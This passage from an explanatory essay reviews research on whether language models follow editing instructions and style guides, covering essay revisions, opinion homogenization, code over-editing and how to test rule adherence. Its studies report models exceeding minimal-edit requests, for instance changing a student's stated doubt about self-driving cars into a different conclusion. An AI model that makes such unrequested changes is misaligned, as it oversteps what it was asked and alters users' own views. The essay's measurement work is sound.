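In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested narrower requests. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments. Some prompts asked for minimal edits or for grammar corrections only. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives.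 The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Some edits changed the writer's conclusion. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". An edit meant to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turned a doubt about the technology into a condition for introducing it. Correcting the grammar did not require that change, just as Wikipedia's neutrality policy did not require some of GPT-4's extra edits.

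The design makes it harder to tell which changes were unrequested. The experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that received them and was asked to correct grammar had conflicting instructions. But the comments can't explain the whole shift, because the emotional tone changed even more when the models didn't receive them.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness and gave some of them access to GPT-4o mini. Compared with people who had no access, those who relied heavily on the model wrote 68.9% more essays that took neither side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them, so the model may have caused only part of the difference.

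The two studies interpret similar evidence differently. Both used versions of the same small embedding model to compare meaning. Van Nuenen found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the rewrites and the originals, and takes this as a sign that mainly the style had changed. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions all moved in a similar direction, and conclude that the meaning had changed. Pauli and colleagues found that a similarity score can miss a change of meaning, so both conclusions can be right.

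Unrequested changes are easier to measure when the evaluator knows what needed changing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote more than necessary. Telling the models to preserve the rest of the code reduced the average excess change from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. An evaluator could test a style guide the same way, by planting violations in texts that follow it and counting every change that didn't repair one.

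### What a publisher needs

Publishers often don't need to know why a model's rewrites match the style guide. If 98% of them have numbers in the right form, a copyeditor has to correct the other 2%, whether the model followed the rule or would have written that way anyway. Choosing the model that the rule affects most could mean choosing the worse one. Suppose the rule raises the share of correct rewrites from 60% to 90% for one model and from 97% to 98% for another. The rule affects the first model much more, but 10% of that model's rewrites still need correcting, compared with 2% of the second's.

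The plain adherence rate is therefore the right measure for deciding whether a model is good enough for a publisher's current work, as long as the test drafts resemble the real ones and a separate check covers meaning and side effects. The publisher doesn't need to subtract the baseline for this decision.

A publisher that wants to shorten a long prompt can use the baseline to find rules that have no effect on the current model, although the next model may need them. If the publisher plans to reverse a rule or serve clients with different guides, it needs the reversed-rule test, because the adherence rate under the old rule can't show what the model will do under the new one.

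To say that a model "can be controlled" is to predict how it will respond to untested instructions, so the claim needs evidence from more than one style guide and more than one collection of drafts.

### Evidence for a general claim

The effect of a rule can depend on the kind of text. In van Nuenen's study, contractions fell much more in transcripts of speech (*d* = −1.15) than in written recollections (*d* = −0.11), so a rule against contractions would have a different baseline in each. A general claim would need drafts from several genres, including some that break the rule and some where the model's habits work against following it.

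Models may do well on familiar kinds of rule and badly on new ones. Many leading models, including some quite small ones, scored above 80% on IFEval. But when *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced 58 new kinds of instruction, such as using no word more than once, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, scored below 50%. The new rules may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't show how much the models had relied on familiarity. To support a claim about style rules in general, a test would need rules that developers are unlikely to have used in training, as well as the rare combinations that Chang and colleagues sampled.

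**Wordings.** A guide can word the same limit as "use no more than 20 words" or "avoid sentences of more than 20 words". *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared wordings of rules about counts and quantities while keeping the task, the target and the checking program the same. A model could meet a rule in one wording and fail it in another, and the ranking of models changed too, even though people broadly agreed that the wordings set the same target. The paper recommends reporting the average, the result for the worst wording, and the gap between the best and the worst.

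Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a method for estimating which outputs a user can reach by changing a model's input. They found that the controllability of language models and image generators was fragile and depended heavily on the experimental setting. Any claim about control should therefore name the model version, the prompt and the task.

How well a result generalizes to other rules depends more on the number of rules tested than on the number of texts. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 rules on 1,000 drafts each, and the model switches reliably between every rule and its opposite. By the Wilson formula, the 95% interval for the share of similar rules that the model would follow in both directions runs from 84% to 100%. Testing more drafts under the same 20 rules would not narrow this interval, because its sample size is the number of rules. The interval also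 assumes that the evaluator picked the 20 rules at random from all the rules the claim covers. If they all concern punctuation and numbers, the result is weak evidence about whether the model can adopt a neutral tone or stop using one.
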